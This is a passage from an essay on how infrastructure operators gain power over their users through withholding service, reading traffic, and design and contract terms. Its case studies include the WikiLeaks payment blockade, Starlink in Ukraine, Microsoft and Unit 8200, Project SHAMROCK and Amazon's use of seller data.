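A cloud provider that wanted to stop serving a pensions ministry would first need a reason that fits the contract. It could probably find one, because it wrote the terms, and a ban on illegal or harmful use covers many things when the provider decides what counts. Someone at the firm would then have to make the decision, which staff could carry out quickly by changing a setting.

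The decision to withhold service may come from the very top of a firm. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had disabled services to an Israeli military unit after a review of nearly six weeks. Reuters (2025) reports that SpaceX's owner gave an order to an engineer and the staff complied. According to the Reykjavík Grapevine, the Icelandic card processor Valitor withheld service within hours of signing a contract to handle donations for WikiLeaks.

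Microsoft told its customer about the decision, whereas Ukrainian forces say they had no warning when their satellite links slowed in October 2026. A customer who objects may have no remedy except a lawsuit, and the service can stay off until a court decides.

Closing an account is only one way to withhold a service.

| Form | What the operator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ending an account | Stops serving a particular user | Card networks refuse donations to WikiLeaks |
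| Refusing to extend service | Leaves a place without coverage | Starlink stays off near Crimea |
| Limiting a function | Keeps the service on but restricts what it can do | Military drones lose their connection above 160 km/h |
| Holding the option | Nothing, but others know it could act | Italian officials hesitate to rely on Starlink |

A user whose account has been closed can usually tell who closed it. A limit on connection speed is harder to trace to the operator, because it can look like a bad signal. An operator that refuses to extend coverage can truthfully say that it shut nothing off, because the user never had service there.

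When an operator has not withheld service, the only evidence of its power is how other people behave. A person familiar with the views of Italy's president told Reuters that the country needed assurances "that we can't be shut down", and that Musk's word was not enough. In 2025, during a quarrel with President Donald Trump, Musk threatened to decommission the spacecraft that carries American astronauts. He withdrew the threat, but NASA's lawyers had already felt obliged to explore whether it counted as notice to end the contract.

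### The payment blockade of WikiLeaks

In late 2010 WikiLeaks, a non-profit organisation that publishes leaked documents, released American diplomatic cables from a collection of about 250,000. Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Bank of America stopped processing donations to it that December, although no injunction required them to. *Internet Privatization, WikiLeaks, and Free Expression* (Daly, 2014) reports that Visa, PayPal and Bank of America said WikiLeaks had violated their terms of service. Mastercard said that WikiLeaks was engaging in illegal activity, although no court or other legal authority had reached that conclusion.

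American politicians had condemned the release, and some pressured companies. Tableau Software, whose software was used to chart the cables, said it had acted partly on a non-binding request from Senator Joe Lieberman, who chaired the Senate's homeland security committee. The Guardian reported "heavy political pressure" on Amazon to stop hosting the WikiLeaks site, but Amazon did not acknowledge any such pressure. Daly describes no such request to the payment firms. They may have feared for their brands, or they may have anticipated what the politicians wanted.

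The American government would have struggled to do the same openly, because the First Amendment protects publishers from the government but not from companies. Michael Birnhack and Niva Elkin-Koren, whom Daly cites, argued that private firms could therefore contain the leak more effectively than the state, and with less risk of a legal challenge.

Withdrawing technical services had little effect on WikiLeaks. Amazon dropped it, as did EveryDNS, which directed visitors to its site, but copies on other servers kept the site available. Donations were harder to reroute. Xipwire, a small mobile payment company, offered to take them, but WikiLeaks said it had lost 95% of its revenue, and it suspended publication in 2011.

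Nobody has independently confirmed the size of the loss. WikiLeaks put it at more than $20 million by the spring of 2013, according to the trade publication Finextra. Its payment processor, the Icelandic firm DataCell, told Reuters in a report carried by VINnews that it had been handling about €70,000 a day just before the cut-off, though publicity about the cables may have inflated that rate. When the two sued Visa and Valitor in July 2013, they sought about €50 million for lost donations, according to WL Central's *WikiLeaks and DataCell sue Visa/Valitor for 9 billion ISK* (2013), but their lawyer put the minimum for the whole claim at €15.5 million. The gap reflects how hard it is to estimate what donors would have given.

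DataCell first tried competition law, complaining to the European Commission in July 2011 that the card companies had acted as a cartel or abused a dominant position. The Commission declined to pursue the complaint in a preliminary decision in late 2012. It reasoned that DataCell could still serve other customers and that competition in the wider market would survive even if DataCell left. It also accepted that the card networks probably had a good reason to refuse service, namely to avoid criminal liability and damage to their brands.

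Contract law worked better. DataCell's agreement with Valitor stated that the payments were for WikiLeaks, so Valitor could hardly claim it had not known. On 24 April 2013 Iceland's Supreme Court held that Valitor had unlawfully ended the contract. Computerworld's *WikiLeaks donations by Visa ruled OK in Iceland* (2013) reports that the court gave Valitor 15 days to reopen the service or pay a daily fine of 800,000 krónur (about $6,830).

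The ruling bound only Valitor, but a card payment also passes through the donor's bank and the card network. If either refused the payment, Valitor would have nothing to process. Alexander Reed Kelly raised this problem in *WikiLeaks Claims a TKO Over Visa in Iceland* after the first judgment in 2012. Mastercard reversed its position in 2013, about two and a half years into the blockade, and DataCell resumed processing donations.

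### Starlink in Ukraine

Two days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, a Ukrainian minister asked Musk on Twitter for Starlink terminals. Musk replied ten hours later that the service was active. Ukraine used Starlink to reach state data kept in the cloud, and its army used it to talk to front-line troops, watch drone video and aim artillery. Ukraine had received more than 50,000 terminals by April 2025. Poland had bought about half of them and paid the subscriptions, so Ukraine depended on a service that another country often paid for.

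In 2023 Musk's biographer, Walter Isaacson, wrote that Musk had ordered Starlink to disable coverage around Russian-annexed Crimea to stop a Ukrainian attack on Russian ships in September 2022. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded that his account was flawed. The best-supported version is therefore that Musk refused to extend service. DW reported that the Pentagon would not give details, citing operational security.

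Reuters reported a different incident from the same weeks. Three people familiar with the matter said Musk told Michael Nicolls, a senior Starlink engineer, to cut coverage in areas including Kherson, a southern region that Ukraine was trying to retake. Employees then deactivated at least a hundred terminals. One of them said this happened on 30 September 2022, and the other two said it was around then.

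Soldiers and drone specialists in the area confirmed that they lost their connections, one for several hours and another for several days. A Ukrainian military official and an adviser to the armed forces said the failure prevented troops from surrounding a Russian position at Beryslav, although Ukraine later recaptured the town. The outage is well supported, but the claim that Musk ordered it rests on three anonymous sources, and his motive is less certain still. The sources believed he feared that Ukrainian advances could provoke a Russian nuclear strike, a worry some senior American officials shared.

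SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not say which part was wrong. In March 2025, before the report appeared, Musk had written that "we would never do such a thing". But in February 2023 SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, had said publicly that the company never intended Ukraine to use Starlink for offensive purposes and had taken steps to prevent this. Reuters could not establish whether the Kherson shutdown was one of those steps.

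The Ukrainian government did not start a dispute with Starlink. A minister publicly expressed trust in the service in November 2022, and by February 2023 he said that every terminal in the country worked properly. The government may have been grateful for a service that had kept the state running, or wary of criticizing a provider it could not replace.

Ukraine itself later had reason to ask for restrictions, because from December 2025 Russian forces used Starlink on a large scale to steer attack drones. *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* (Khimich, 2026) describes the response, a "whitelist" in force since 2 February 2026. Ukraine lists the terminals that may operate in the country, and SpaceX blocks the rest. Russian terminals failed in large numbers within days, but Ukrainian officers disagreed about the effect. In *Starlink ‘catastrophe’ for Russia as Musk shuts down access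 across front line*, some told The Kyiv Independent that Russian assaults had slowed, while others had noticed no change. A Russian agent also turned out to have registered more than 1,000 terminals on the whitelist.

In mid-October 2026, a restriction hit Ukraine's own drones. Their Starshield connections began to fail above about 160 km/h. Starshield is a military version of Starlink that runs over the same satellites, and Ukraine receives it under American government contracts. An adviser to Ukraine's president said the forces had received no warning and that several missions had failed, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026). At the time, the United States was pressing Ukraine to stop striking Russian oil refineries.

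Neither SpaceX nor the American government has accepted responsibility for the Starshield slowdown in Ukraine. Musk said the government owned and controlled Starshield, and that the military and ultimately the president decided any limits. Trump told reporters, "It wasn't me, and I don't think it was Elon" (IBTimes UK, *Lawmakers Press Elon Musk on Who Ordered Ukraine Starshield Slowdown*, 2026).

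Anonymous sources also disagree about who made the decision. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* and the Wall Street Journal attribute it to Musk. Banco and Slattery's *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), published by Reuters, attributes it to the White House. The accounts may overlap, since one of the Journal's sources said that Musk and Trump had discussed the restriction by phone beforehand, according to UNN's *Musk himself ordered Starshield's operations for Ukraine to be restricted* (2026). As long as both men deny responsibility for the decision, Ukraine cannot know whom to ask to reverse it.

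On 24 October Ukraine's defence ministry said that both services were working at more than 400 km/h again. Mint's *How Starlink limits force Ukraine to fight with the brakes on*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, says that Trump had asked Musk to restore the service after a backlash that included American lawmakers. Drone units met the limit again from 10 November, this time over Russian-occupied areas, and it was still in place later that month. According to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026), SpaceX told the news site Ars Technica that "there has been no change". But Ukraine's chargé d'affaires in Washington said that daily tests in various areas had given the same result for five days.

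Interceptor drones flying at 160 km/h have little chance of catching Russia's jet-powered drones. Slower attack drones are easier to shoot down, so a unit may need more of them to hit one target. President Volodymyr Zelensky also objected to the limit applying in occupied territory. He said that restricting the service there partly conceded that the territory was not Ukraine's, according to UNIAN's *Democrats in Congress are threatening to cut off funding for SpaceX*.

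### Microsoft and Unit 8200

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing intercepted phone calls of Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review nine days later. On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence for parts of the story, including the use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. It had therefore disabled some of the Israeli defence ministry's subscriptions.

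Microsoft cited a clause in its standard terms that forbids the use of its technology for mass surveillance of civilians. It had promised not to read the customer's files, so investigators looked instead at Microsoft's own financial statements, internal documents and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian because some of its sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain without breaking that promise. Without the journalists, Microsoft might not have discovered that the customer was violating its terms.

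Microsoft also faced pressure from its own staff. A dozen employees lost their jobs or faced arrest after protests over its work for Israel, according to The New Arab. Published sources do not show how much the protests influenced the company.

The withdrawal was narrow. Microsoft continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, and Human Rights Watch (2025) and other groups urged it to suspend everything that contributed to abuses. The withdrawal also came late, since the unit appears to have moved its recordings out of the Netherlands within days of the first article, according to a Guardian report reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Intelligence sources said the unit planned to put them on Amazon's cloud. Amazon did not comment, and the digital-rights group EFF says that neither Amazon nor Google gave it a substantive answer about their work for Israel.

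Copying recordings is much simpler than rebuilding software, and Unit 8200 had a strong motive to hurry, so this speed need not contradict the British finding that cloud customers almost never change provider.

### The cases compared

| | Card firms and WikiLeaks | Starlink and Ukraine | Microsoft and Unit 8200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What can the operator do?** | Refuse donations | Leave areas without coverage, block single terminals, cap speeds | Disable storage and AI services |
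| **Who would notice?** | WikiLeaks and its donors, at once | Soldiers, within seconds, though they may not know the cause | The unit, at once; the public, when Microsoft announced it |
| **Who can overrule it?** | A court, which took about two years and bound one processor | No Ukrainian authority; possibly the American government | Possibly a court; Microsoft announced no route of appeal |
| **How long would replacement take?** | Little time for the website; years for card donations | Still no full substitute in late 2026 | Apparently days for the recordings; unknown for the AI services |

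Only Ukraine's case fully fits the narrow definition of infrastructural power over a government. Ukraine's army could carry out some of the government's decisions only through SpaceX's system, and SpaceX, at least in 2022, had discretion over how that system worked. Israel's military depended too little on Microsoft for the withdrawal of service to stop it. WikiLeaks was not a government, but its case shows how much several payment firms can do when they refuse the same user together.

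### May a firm choose its customers?

"Microsoft is not a government or a country," Smith wrote, adding that like every company it decides what to offer its customers. American law gives this defence considerable support. Daly notes that a company refusing to serve a publisher may even be exercising its own right to free expression. Firms also argue that nobody should force them to take part in harm. Microsoft did not want to help watch a civilian population, and Musk's supporters can say that he did not want his satellites to help start a nuclear war.

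A firm's freedom to choose its customers is easy to defend when the people it refuses can go elsewhere. If a printer turns down a leaflet, its author can walk to the next shop. Daly argues that users are worse off in a market with only one or a few suppliers, because they are less likely to find a real competitor to the firm that refused them. WikiLeaks could find a replacement for Amazon but not for Visa and Mastercard together. The lack of alternatives is also the usual argument for making an indispensable firm a common carrier.

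The objection to taking part in harm does not weaken in the same way. If Microsoft had been the only company able to store the recordings, it would have been more deeply involved in the surveillance, and refusing would have done more to stop the surveillance. But a mistaken refusal does more damage when the user has no alternative. WikiLeaks lost most of its income, by its own account, over alleged crimes that no court had confirmed. Having fewer alternatives therefore strengthens the case for advance notice, written reasons and a quick hearing before somebody outside the firm.

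Even if SpaceX was right to limit offensive use of Starlink in Ukraine, advance notice would have mattered, because commanders who know where coverage ends can plan around it. Near Kherson, troops who had relied on Starlink lost it during an advance, and some could not tell whether the cause was a fault, sabotage or something else.

### How a cut-off can backfire

An operator that openly cuts off an important user draws scrutiny from people with power over it. After the Starshield restrictions, Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, questioned whether Congress could keep funding systems that the government did not fully control. Senators from both parties asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. SpaceX could lose billions of dollars in government contracts, but Congress cannot easily withhold the money because, as UNIAN points out, American defence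 relies on some of the same systems.

Users also look for substitutes. Ukraine has tested its own guidance system and is working on satellites, according to ČT24's *Omezení „Hvězdného štítu” Ukrajině odhalilo zranitelnost moderních armád*. Taiwan, which worries about Musk's business interests in China, is developing its own satellite network. Poland already pays for several systems so that one can fail without cutting off its forces.

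Progress towards alternatives is slow, however. In late 2026 Ukrainian units were trying mobile networks, an Israeli satellite service called HiSKY, and radio relays between drones. Mint reports that mobile signals are easier to jam, that HiSKY needs specialists present during missions, and that relayed video often lags. Many drones would have to go back to the manufacturer before they could use another system. Four years after the Kherson outage, SpaceX could still restrict its service without losing the customer.

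Regulation has been slower still. The European Parliament asked the Commission in November 2012 for measures to stop card companies refusing payments to businesses and non-profits, but according to the campaign group EDRi, the Commission let the blocking continue.

People can react in these ways only if they know the operator acted. The Kherson outage was reported within days, but nobody publicly attributed it to an order from Musk until nearly three years later. Operators therefore have a reason to prefer restrictions that look like faults. During the October 2026 slowdown, one Ukrainian corps found that connections could drop for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 km/h, according to The Free Press Journal's *Ukraine Says SpaceX Capped Starlink For Its Military, Disrupting Drone Missions*. A pilot who loses the picture for that long cannot tell whether someone has changed a setting or the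 signal is bad.

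## Reading what the network carries

An operator that copies a message leaves even less trace than one that slows a connection, because the message still arrives on time.

### What an operator can learn

A telegraph clerk had to read every message in order to send it. A cloud provider can often read the files it stores.

Even without reading messages, network operators know who contacted whom, when, and how much data passed between them. They need this information to deliver messages and send bills. If a pensions ministry's lawyers exchange forty messages in a week with a firm that specialises in contract disputes, the operator can guess that a lawsuit is coming.

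Patterns across many records can reveal plans that nobody has put in a message. Suppose the ministry normally runs its forecasting software four times a year, then runs it three hundred times in a fortnight. The cloud provider might conclude that the government is about to change the pension age, well before parliament hears of it.

The provider knows how much data the ministry stores and which software it runs. This knowledge helps the provider bargain, though it does not by itself give it power over the ministry. The provider can use it to estimate the ministry's switching costs, and so judge how far it can raise its price before the ministry leaves. The ministry knows far less about the provider's costs.

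An operator could also threaten to publish what it has seen, or could pass it to officials in return for favourable treatment. It may have influence even if it reads nothing, because a minister who believes that her provider can see her messages may avoid discussing a bill that would regulate the provider.

### Western Union and the election of 1876

Western Union merged with its main rivals in 1866. According to Blondheim (2004), in *Rehearsal for media regulation*, the company held more than 90% of the American telegraph business from then on. The merger started a debate in Congress over whether one corporation should control the industry, as Wolff describes in *The Telegraph Act of 1866*.

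Western Union was closely allied with the Associated Press (AP), a group of newspaper associations that supplied news by telegraph. Kovarik (2023), in *Three monopolies that built the telegraph*, describes an exclusive contract that gave the AP low rates and protected Western Union from criticism. Contemporaries called the pair "a double-headed monopoly". According to Blondheim, few Americans had heard of the AP, although practically every newspaper reader read its reports.

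Western Union also kept a copy of each telegram. History News Network's *Communications Companies Have Been Spying on You Since the 19th Century* points out that anyone with a contact inside the company could see one.

In the 1876 presidential election, the Democrat Samuel Tilden won more popular votes than the Republican Rutherford B. Hayes, but the parties disputed who had won several states. Congress set up a fifteen-man commission to decide. According to the Rutherford B. Hayes Presidential Library's *Another Look at the Election of 1876*, the commission awarded all twenty disputed electoral votes to Hayes, who won by one electoral vote.

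The most serious accusation against Western Union is that it spied for Hayes. Lasar (2011) writes that during the dispute the company secretly gave leading Democrats' telegrams to the AP's general agent, who passed the information to Hayes's camp with advice on how to proceed. History News Network, drawing on Tim Wu's book *The Master Switch*, gives a different account of the days just after the vote. It says that Western Union leaked a telegram to the New York Times showing that the Democrats were unsure they had won, and that the newspaper alerted the Republicans, who decided to fight on.

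Both accounts were written more than a century after the events, and there are reasons to be careful with them. Lasar calls the AP's agent Henry Nash Smith, the name of a literary scholar born in 1906, but the agent was William Henry Smith, a friend of Hayes. The Times may not have needed a leak, since in a common account of election night Democratic officials themselves asked the newspaper how many electoral votes it gave Tilden.

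The evidence that the AP slanted its news is better. *News Over the Wires*, Blondheim's book about the telegraph and the press, describes the AP's coverage of Hayes's election as extremely biased, and Tilden's supporters nicknamed the agency the "Hayessociated Press". But an agency can print one-sided reports without reading anybody's telegrams. The book also suggests that the AP's monopoly may not have been complete or stable, because the AP constantly had to negotiate with Western Union.

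The best-documented leak of telegrams from the 1876 election started in Congress. Haworth (1906), in *The Hayes-Tilden Disputed Election of 1876*, reconstructed it largely from testimony to congressional committees. In January 1877 Congress ordered Western Union to hand over the telegrams that leaders of both parties had sent during the campaign and the dispute. There were more than 30,000, many in cipher. The committees later returned what everyone took to be the full set, which was burned in New York.

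About 750 telegrams had in fact stayed behind. By May 1878, George Bullock had them. He was a messenger for the Senate committee and a protégé of its Republican chairman. When Bullock left to become consul in Cologne, he gave them to an acquaintance, who passed them to a senior official in the Post Office. Some then reached the New York Tribune, a fiercely Republican newspaper, whose staff broke the ciphers.

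The Tribune published the results in October 1878, shortly before the congressional elections. They showed that Democratic agents had discussed paying $50,000 for a vote on the board that certified Florida's election, and $80,000 for a majority of South Carolina's. Tilden's nephew, who lived in his house, was one of the men who approved such offers. Tilden denied knowing about any of the negotiations.

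American Heritage says the telegrams came from Western Union's own files. If Haworth is right about how they got out, the company had been ordered to hand them over, and people connected with the government then used them for their party.

Democrats also claimed that William Orton, Western Union's president, had let Republicans remove their incriminating telegrams before Congress got the rest. A House committee questioned telegraph officials and several Republicans in 1879 but found no proof that such telegrams had ever existed. Haworth reports that all the surviving Republican telegrams were innocuous, which we would expect whether Orton had let Republicans remove the incriminating ones or they had never sent any.

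Western Union had a motive to please politicians. Hochfelder (2011), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, counts more than seventy bills for a government telegraph between 1866 and 1890, any of which could have ruined the company. Western Union also had copies of telegrams, but nobody has shown that it used them to put Hayes in the White House.

### Project SHAMROCK

The records are much better for Project SHAMROCK, under which three American companies gave the government copies of international telegrams from 1945 to 1975. The main source is *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*, part of the final report of the Church Committee, a Senate committee that investigated the intelligence agencies.

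During the Second World War, censorship laws let the American military read all international telegrams. As the war ended in August 1945, the Army wanted to keep reading foreign governments' telegrams, so it sent two men to New York to ask the telegraph companies for access.

An official at ITT "very definitely and finally refused" to cooperate with the Army's plan. Western Union agreed to cooperate unless the attorney general ruled the plan illegal. The Army then went back to ITT and suggested that it would not want to be the only company to hold out. ITT's president agreed on condition that the attorney general found the plan legal. RCA's president said he was also willing, but wanted to hear from the attorney general first.

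The Communications Act of 1934 forbade anyone who transmitted a message to divulge its contents, and lawyers for all three companies advised them to refuse. Executives also feared that the telegraph workers' union would expose them. The committee found no document in which the attorney general gave his approval, but ITT and Western Union were taking part by 1 September, and RCA had joined by 9 October.

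In 1947 the companies demanded assurances from President Harry Truman as well. James Forrestal, the secretary of defense, told ITT and RCA that he spoke for Truman and that they would not face prosecution, but warned that he could not bind his successors. In June 1948 his office tried to get Congress to change the law. The Senate's judiciary committee approved an amendment in a closed session, though not unanimously, and the amendment died because the Defense Department did not want an open debate. Forrestal's successor repeated the promises in 1949, and the companies apparently never asked again.

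The procedure differed from company to company.

| | RCA Global | ITT World Communications | Western Union International |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What the government received** | Nearly all international telegrams | Nearly all international telegrams | Telegrams of certain foreign targets, and all those to one country |
| **Who sorted them** | Government staff | Government staff | Mostly company employees |
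| **Form of the copies** | Paper tape and microfilm, then magnetic tape from 1963 | Microfilm and paper tape, then magnetic tape from about 1965 | Microfilm |
| **End of participation** | 1975 | 1975 | 1972 |

The executive in charge at RCA rejected an Army proposal to tap the overseas lines because he thought it unworkable. He also did not want his employees to sort the telegrams. So the company supplied the punched paper tapes of all its international messages, and Army staff picked out the foreign ones in an office on RCA's premises.

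The National Security Agency (NSA), which Truman created in 1952 to intercept foreign communications, inherited the programme. After RCA began using magnetic tape, couriers took the reels from New York to the agency's headquarters in Maryland, where staff copied them and sent them back the same day. To avoid these trips, the CIA rented an office in Manhattan in 1966, disguised as a business that processed television tapes, and the NSA did the copying there.

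Magnetic tape let the government search telegrams by content. Several witnesses said that when the telegrams were on paper, their volume alone would probably have prevented this. From 1964 the NSA's computers could search RCA's traffic for particular names, including those on "watch lists" of Americans that other agencies supplied. By the late 1960s the lists included people active in the antiwar and civil rights movements. The companies had agreed to help with foreign intelligence, and no witness could remember a company asking whether the NSA read its American customers' telegrams.

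Nobody knows how many telegrams the government read in all. The NSA estimated that its analysts examined about 150,000 a month in the programme's last two or three years.

According to a 1946 Army letter, only two or three people in a company knew of the arrangement. Later, it was mainly mid-level managers who knew, and they assumed that somebody had checked its legality at the start. In the 1960s an executive at Western Union International came across the government's microfilm machine in the transmission room and wanted to know whose it was. An NSA courier said he came from the Defense Department and did not know the basis for the arrangement. At the NSA itself, many employees had heard of the programme, but only the director, his deputy and one manager were responsible for it. The deputy, Louis Tordella, believed that no president after Truman knew about it.

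### How the Senate found out

The exposure began with an unrelated review. *Unlucky SHAMROCK*, by the Church Committee lawyer Snider, recounts that in May 1975 the committee's staff received about 800 pages of CIA employees' recollections of possible abuses. One passage mentioned an office in New York where the NSA copied telegrams. The NSA gave Snider nothing useful for months. It arranged a briefing only after the New York Times reported in August that the agency was eavesdropping on Americans. Tordella, who had retired, then told Snider most of the story at his home one Sunday afternoon.

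The defense secretary had already ended the programme that May. The NSA said the programme no longer produced much of value and was increasingly at risk of exposure. President Gerald Ford's administration asked the committee not to publish its report, and especially not to name the companies, but the committee voted to publish. Its chairman, Frank Church, read the report into the public record on 6 November 1975.

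An NSA employee produced the files on the 1945 meetings only in March 1976, just as the Church Committee was finishing its work. The companies had no files of their own. According to the committee's public report (Church Committee, 1975), they had decided at the outset not to keep any documents.

### Who had power over whom

SHAMROCK meets both conditions of the narrow definition of infrastructural power. The government could read international telegrams on this scale only through the companies' systems, and the companies could refuse, as ITT briefly did. Yet they asked only for protection from prosecution, and received only a spoken promise that the next administration could ignore.

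The companies and the NSA denied that the government had given any money or favours in return, and the committee found none. Both had an interest in denying it, and a company that keeps no documents leaves little for investigators to find. But ITT's change of mind suggests that the pressure came from the Army, and cooperating later hurt the companies. A House subcommittee attacked their executives in public, and people whose telegrams might have been copied sued them.

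The government gained power over the people who sent telegrams, and the companies supplied the means. Political scientists call the advantage a state gains from such access the "panopticon effect". A secret arrangement between an operator and a government may therefore be weak evidence that the operator itself has political power. To show that it does, we would need evidence that officials gave it something they would otherwise have refused.

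Snider had feared that naming the companies would deter others from helping the intelligence agencies. Twenty-three years later, he found that cooperation had continued, but companies' lawyers were more involved and responsible officials now signed written agreements.

### Amazon and its sellers

Amazon is an example of an operator that profited from what it saw, though its power was over sellers and not over a government. It runs a marketplace where independent sellers offer goods, and it also sells goods there itself. It sees how many people look at each seller's products, how many they buy and how often they complain. Each seller sees these figures only for its own products.

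In November 2020 the European Commission took the preliminary view that Amazon had broken competition law in Germany and France, its largest markets in the EU. Amazon's retail business used automated systems to decide what to sell and at what price, and those systems drew on non-public data about independent sellers. The Commission argued that this let Amazon avoid the normal risks of retail.

Suppose a seller tries out ten new products at €20,000 each. Nine fail and one sells well, so finding the successful one has cost €200,000. A competitor that can see everyone's sales waits for the result and copies only that product, perhaps for €20,000. It can then undercut the seller, who still has to earn back the cost of the nine failures.

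Amazon disputed the Commission's view but offered commitments that became legally binding in December 2022. It promised not to use non-public data about sellers' marketplace activity in its own retail business, which competes with them. The promise covers employees and automated tools and lasts five years. An independent trustee monitors compliance, and the Commission can fine Amazon up to 10% of its annual turnover for a breach.

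The case ended more than three years after the investigation opened, without a finding that Amazon had broken the law, and no court tested the evidence. Sellers could hardly have brought the case themselves, because a seller who loses sales to a similar Amazon product cannot tell whether Amazon used the seller's data or came up with the same idea independently.

### What encryption hides

The politicians of 1876 knew that telegraph clerks could read their messages, so they used ciphers. John Hassard, one of the two men who broke the ciphers for the *Tribune*, explained his methods in *Cryptography in Politics* (1879). He relied heavily on information that the senders had not hidden.

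One dispatch from the dispute consisted entirely of numbers. Its date, signature and address suggested that it concerned the governor's powers in canvassing, or officially counting, the votes. The codebreakers therefore looked for the word "canvass", whose second and fifth letters match, as do its last two. They found that pattern in the sequence 84, 66, 33, 87, 66, 27, 27, and worked out the rest of the alphabet from there.

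In the most important dispatches, the senders had replaced revealing words and then scrambled the word order. Hassard noticed that the number of words was always a multiple of five, and realised that recipients could tell from a message's length how to unscramble it.

Guesses like these do not break modern ciphers. But whoever delivers a message still needs to know where to send it, and can usually see when it was sent and roughly how long it is. Senders can hide some of this by routing messages through several intermediaries or padding them to a standard length, but this makes communication slower and more expensive.

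Encryption can also attract attention. An NSA official told Snider that the agency searched the SHAMROCK tapes for telegrams that appeared to be encrypted.

How much encryption hides from an operator depends on who holds the keys. Many services encrypt a message only on its way to the operator, which then decrypts it, so the operator can read the message but an outsider on the line cannot. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient have the keys, so the operator carries text it cannot read. End-to-end encryption would not have helped Amazon's sellers, because Amazon has to know what a customer has ordered to process the sale. An AI company that runs a model on its own servers normally also has to process a user's question in readable form.

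The pensions ministry could encrypt its backups and keep the keys to itself. Records are harder to protect while software is using them to calculate two million pensions, because the software normally has to read them unencrypted. Some cloud providers offer chips that shield data during processing, though the ministry then has to trust the chips and their maker. The provider would still know when the ministry ran the software, how long it took and what it cost.

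## Making rules through technical design and terms of service

A technical design affects every user without anyone taking further action, whereas an operator's staff must single out a customer to cut off or a telegram to copy. Suppose the pensions ministry rents an online application form that requires a mobile number. A pensioner without a mobile phone cannot submit the form. Parliament never decided to exclude him and no official turned him down, but the effect is the same as if the law gave pensions only to people with mobile phones.

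People can usually break a statute at the risk of a penalty, but the pensioner cannot submit the form without filling in the compulsory field. The requirement also takes effect for the whole country on the same day, and the provider needs no inspectors to enforce it. Nobody is likely to announce it as a policy, since the programmer who made the field compulsory may only have wanted tidy records.

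### Code, bridges and ways around them

In the January 2000 essay *Lawrence Lessig on the increasing regulation of cyberspace*, the law professor called software and hardware the regulator of the online world. The internet's basic protocols pass data between networks without regard to what the data contain or who sent them. That made both censorship and the policing of child pornography difficult. Lessig warned that firms were already adding systems that could identify users and label content.

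Lessig used proof of age to show how much depends on the details of a system's design. A driving licence reveals its holder's name and address along with the date of birth. An online certificate could confirm only that someone is an adult, or it could reveal all of the holder's details. Engineers will build the private version only if customers or the law give them a reason to. Lessig concluded that the people who write the internet's code would regulate it in any case, and that the public had to decide whether it wanted a part in their choices.

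In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (1980) compared technical decisions to legislation, since both can set the terms of public life for generations. People have the most freedom to choose when they first introduce a technology. After that, equipment, investment and habit make the choice hard to change. One of his examples is a reaper factory in Chicago, whose owner spent about $500,000 on moulding machines in the 1880s. The machines made worse castings at a higher cost, and the factory abandoned them after three years. By then they had replaced the skilled workers who organised the union, which was what the owner wanted. Designs can also exclude people without any such plan. Winner thought buildings and buses shut out disabled people mostly because designers had neglected their needs.

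Winner's best-known example is poorly supported. He reported that Robert Moses, who built many of New York's roads and parks, made some two hundred overpasses on Long Island too low for buses, to keep poor and black people away from Jones Beach. Joerges (1999), in *Do Politics Have Artefacts?*, found that the claim about Moses's motive rested on two conversations reported in a biography. American parkways generally barred buses and lorries anyway, and black New Yorkers could reach the beaches by other routes. If Joerges is right, a published traffic rule kept the buses out and the low bridges made little difference. Schramm (2026), in *Infrastructural Ordering*, still presents the bridges as the most famous example of how a design can restrict people.

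A general objection to treating code as law is that people get around designs, as the other routes to the beach also illustrate. A pensioner can type in a neighbour's phone number, and developers look for functions that a system's maker forgot to block. A design therefore restricts people only as far as the ways around it are unknown, expensive or closed.

### Defaults, interfaces and contract terms

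A default is a setting that applies unless the user changes it. *Reframing platform power* (van Dijck, Nieborg and Poell, 2019) recounts that in July 2018 the European Commission fined Google €4.3 billion for making phone manufacturers pre-install about a dozen of its apps with its Android operating system. Google's chief executive replied that bundling apps improved the user's experience. Phone owners could still install a competitor's app, so the default affected only people who did not bother to, though that may be most people.

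An application programming interface, or API, limits outside developers' choices. It is the set of functions that one piece of software makes available to another. If the maker of an operating system leaves a function out, developers must find a workaround, which the next update may disable.

A firm can break contract terms, unlike rules built into a system's design, but it then risks losing the service. It therefore usually complies and imposes the same terms on its own customers. After two or three steps, a small business may be following a rule written by a company with which it has no contract. Operators can also combine the two methods, as AI developers do when they train a model to refuse certain requests and forbid the same uses in their terms.

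### How phones trace contacts

In the spring of 2020, governments wanted apps that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. In Britain, the project was run by NHSX, the health service's digital technology unit. Its app, like most others, used short-range Bluetooth signals. Each phone broadcast a random number, which changed every few minutes, and recorded the numbers it received from nearby phones. A strong signal suggested that two phones were close together, but signal strength also varied with how people held them.

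Suppose Anna and Ben sit next to each other on a bus for twenty minutes, and Anna tests positive two days later. With central matching, Anna's phone sends the health service a list of the numbers it received on the bus. The health service's computer identifies one as coming from Ben's phone and sends him a warning. With on-device matching, Anna's phone uploads only the keys to the numbers it broadcast. Ben's phone downloads the keys of all infected users, uses them to find Anna's numbers in its own records and warns him, so the health service never learns that Anna and Ben met.

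Britain chose central matching. In a written answer reproduced by Parallel Parliament, ministers argued that a clear picture of which phones had been in contact would help the health service spot false alarms and change its advice as knowledge of the virus improved. Matthew Gould, who ran NHSX, says in his witness statement (Gould, 2025) that the data would have been anonymous and of "enormous value" for following the epidemic and judging which measures worked.

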